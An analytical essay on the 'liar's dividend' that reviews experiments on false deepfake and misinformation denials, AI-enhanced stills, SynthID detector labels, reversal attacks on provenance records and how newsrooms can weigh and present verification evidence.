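In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial. That is a fairly large effect for a single short statement. False claims of misinformation worked better than an apology and at least as well as a plain denial, but they did not reduce trust in the media. A fact-check could cancel the politician's gain.

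The results for video are reassuring but old. Schiff and colleagues collected the last of them before anyone could generate a realistic news clip at home. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the replication 21 months later.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel got a different result in Germany in early 2024, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). Their 182 participants, most of them students, watched a real video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words and read that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read either an invented apology or an invented claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim, and at 3.0 each after the apology.

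The experiment had no group that saw the video without a response, so it doesn't show that the deepfake claim raised anyone's opinion of the politicians. An apology confirms that the politician was at fault, so it may have lowered the scores by itself. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't really contradict Schiff and colleagues' finding that such claims mostly fail against video.

Grohmann and colleagues also asked whether the video looked technically manipulated, on a scale where 4 meant undecided. For one of the two politicians, the average was 4.1 even among people who had just read an apology for what the video showed. If viewers are that unsure about a video whose subject has apologized, a bystander can't expect them to take a shaky clip at face value. However, none of these experiments tested bystanders' footage or accusations backed by forged heatmaps.

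### Real pictures that AI has altered

People who call a picture fake are sometimes right that AI altered it, even though the event it shows really happened. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, people circulated AI-enhanced stills from bystanders' videos. The videos were genuine, but an enhanced still can contain details that no camera recorded.

In ordinary high-definition video with a 65-degree field of view, a phone 15 centimetres long spans about 11 pixels from 20 metres away and about four from 60 metres. Software that enlarges a frame to four times its width and height has to produce 16 pixels for every one the camera recorded. It generates pixels that fit the blurry original and resemble its training pictures, so it might turn a dark smudge in someone's hand into a sharp image of a phone or a gun.

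A newsroom should therefore examine the original frame and publish it alongside any enhanced version. If it publishes only an enhanced still, anyone can correctly show that AI altered the picture and use this to dismiss the video.

Ordinary edits cause the same confusion on a smaller scale. Young and colleagues note in their report for Microsoft that photo apps can apply AI touch-ups without the user realising. News photographers also use editing filters, some of which contain AI tools that can confuse automated checks, as anlen and Alimardani point out in discussing Kouchari's pictures.

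In October 2026, two weeks after Google opened its SynthID checking site to everyone, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied it, and Google updated the detector. The detector may have raised false alarms, or the images may have passed through an AI editing feature that nobody remembered using. If they had, the detector was right that AI was used, but its label could still have convinced people that a real event was invented.

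The wording of a SynthID result can't establish whether a picture is fake or a genuine photo edited with AI. AAP reported that a SynthID check correctly found that Google's AI had generated "all or part" of the Tehran Times's fake picture of a wrecked radar. The same wording would fit a genuine photo of real damage in which the AI had only retouched the sky.

### Reversal attacks

People can also create this confusion on purpose, through the reversal attacks that Young and colleagues warn about.

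In one example from Young and colleagues, somebody uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo, and the tool correctly records that AI changed part of it. If a platform shortens this record to "AI-generated or modified", viewers may dismiss the whole photo. Young and colleagues recommend showing the original as a small preview and marking the area that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. The advice is sensible, but it works only if the platform keeps the record, and most platforms have discarded it in upload tests.

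A related trick is to generate a lookalike of a genuine photo and publicise a detector's verdict on the lookalike. The verdict is correct for the lookalike but doesn't apply to the disputed photo. Journalists should ask which file an accuser tested before they consider the result. Asking this would also have exposed the analysis of the Times photo.

Conversely, an attacker can give a generated picture a false record of having been taken by a camera. Detecting this depends on an accurate and current list of trusted signers. That defence can fail, as when some checking tools kept accepting Nikon's certificates after they had been revoked.

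### Sixty combinations

Young and colleagues modelled 60 combinations of results that a checking tool can get when it looks for a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint. Each check can succeed, fail or be unavailable. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a simplified version of a picture, so a resized or recompressed copy usually has the same code as the original.

| What the checks find | Combinations | Confidence |
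|---|---|---|
| The attached record matches the file exactly | 16 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored record that matches the file exactly | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored record, but the file is different | 10 | Low |
| Only the fingerprint finds a match | 18 | Lowest |
| None of the three finds a known file | 12 | None |

An exact match with the signed record settles the result, even if the software finds no watermark and no matching fingerprint. A fingerprint helps find possible copies but can't give high confidence, because a small edit, such as replacing the phone in a distant figure's hand with a gun, may change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

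Although a third of the combinations (20) give high confidence, Young and colleagues expect most files to fall into the last row until signed records are more common. Their analysis also assumes that a company generated and signed the media on its secure servers. With a phone or camera, the result depends on how well the device protects its key and its software. Even a high-confidence result doesn't mean that the caption is true.

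A newsroom also has to weigh signals that this scheme leaves out, such as detector scores and other people's recordings. Suppose a photo has a valid camera signature, but a detector flags it as fake. To use invented numbers, the signature is 50 times as likely on a genuine photo as on a fake, and the flag is 16 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine one. If the two checks fail independently, the evidence still favours a genuine photo by about three to one (50 ÷ 16). That is too weak to publish on, so it is more useful to ask what could have produced each set of results.

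| Results | How a genuine picture could produce them | How a fake could produce them | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid camera signature, but a detector flags the photo | The detector raised a false alarm | Somebody photographed a generated picture on a screen | A stranger's recording of the same moment |
| An AI watermark, but other recordings agree with the clip | Somebody sharpened a real clip | Somebody based a fake on the other recordings | The unedited file |
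| A record of an AI edit, but the place matches | Somebody retouched the background | Somebody replaced the part that matters | The picture from before the edit |

### What to show the public

Young and colleagues advise makers of verification tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, because people may trust weaker ones too much. They would let forensic investigators see the lower-confidence results too.

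Newsrooms often publish weak evidence along with their doubts about it. In a fact-check of a supposed satellite image of fires in the Iran war, DW told readers that a detector had rated the image as AI-generated with 73% confidence. DW also warned that such tools raise false alarms, and said a reverse image search suggested somebody had added the fires to a real satellite picture.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. A label in a social media feed has room for a few words, while an article can explain why a result is weak and what other evidence there is. Young and colleagues accept that journalists use such results as part of a broader analysis. But DW could have left out the 73%, which was the least useful part of its case and the easiest to quote out of context.

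Showing only strong results puts some witnesses at a disadvantage. As signing spreads, Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of media without a provenance record. They suggest that tools might then need to display a notice when a file's origin can't be established, and they give the example of people who film human rights abuses without access to signing tools. A notice would be more honest than showing nothing, but an accuser could easily post a screenshot of it as proof that the footage is fake.

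Young and colleagues go too far when they call a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake. A signed original would have answered the charge against Kouchari better than his side-by-side comparison did, and anlen and Alimardani want photo agencies to adopt content credentials for this reason. But Vakili's pictures were good protection too, and they showed more of the scene than a signature could. A newsroom that expects a dispute could publish such pictures with the original story, while readers are still paying attention.
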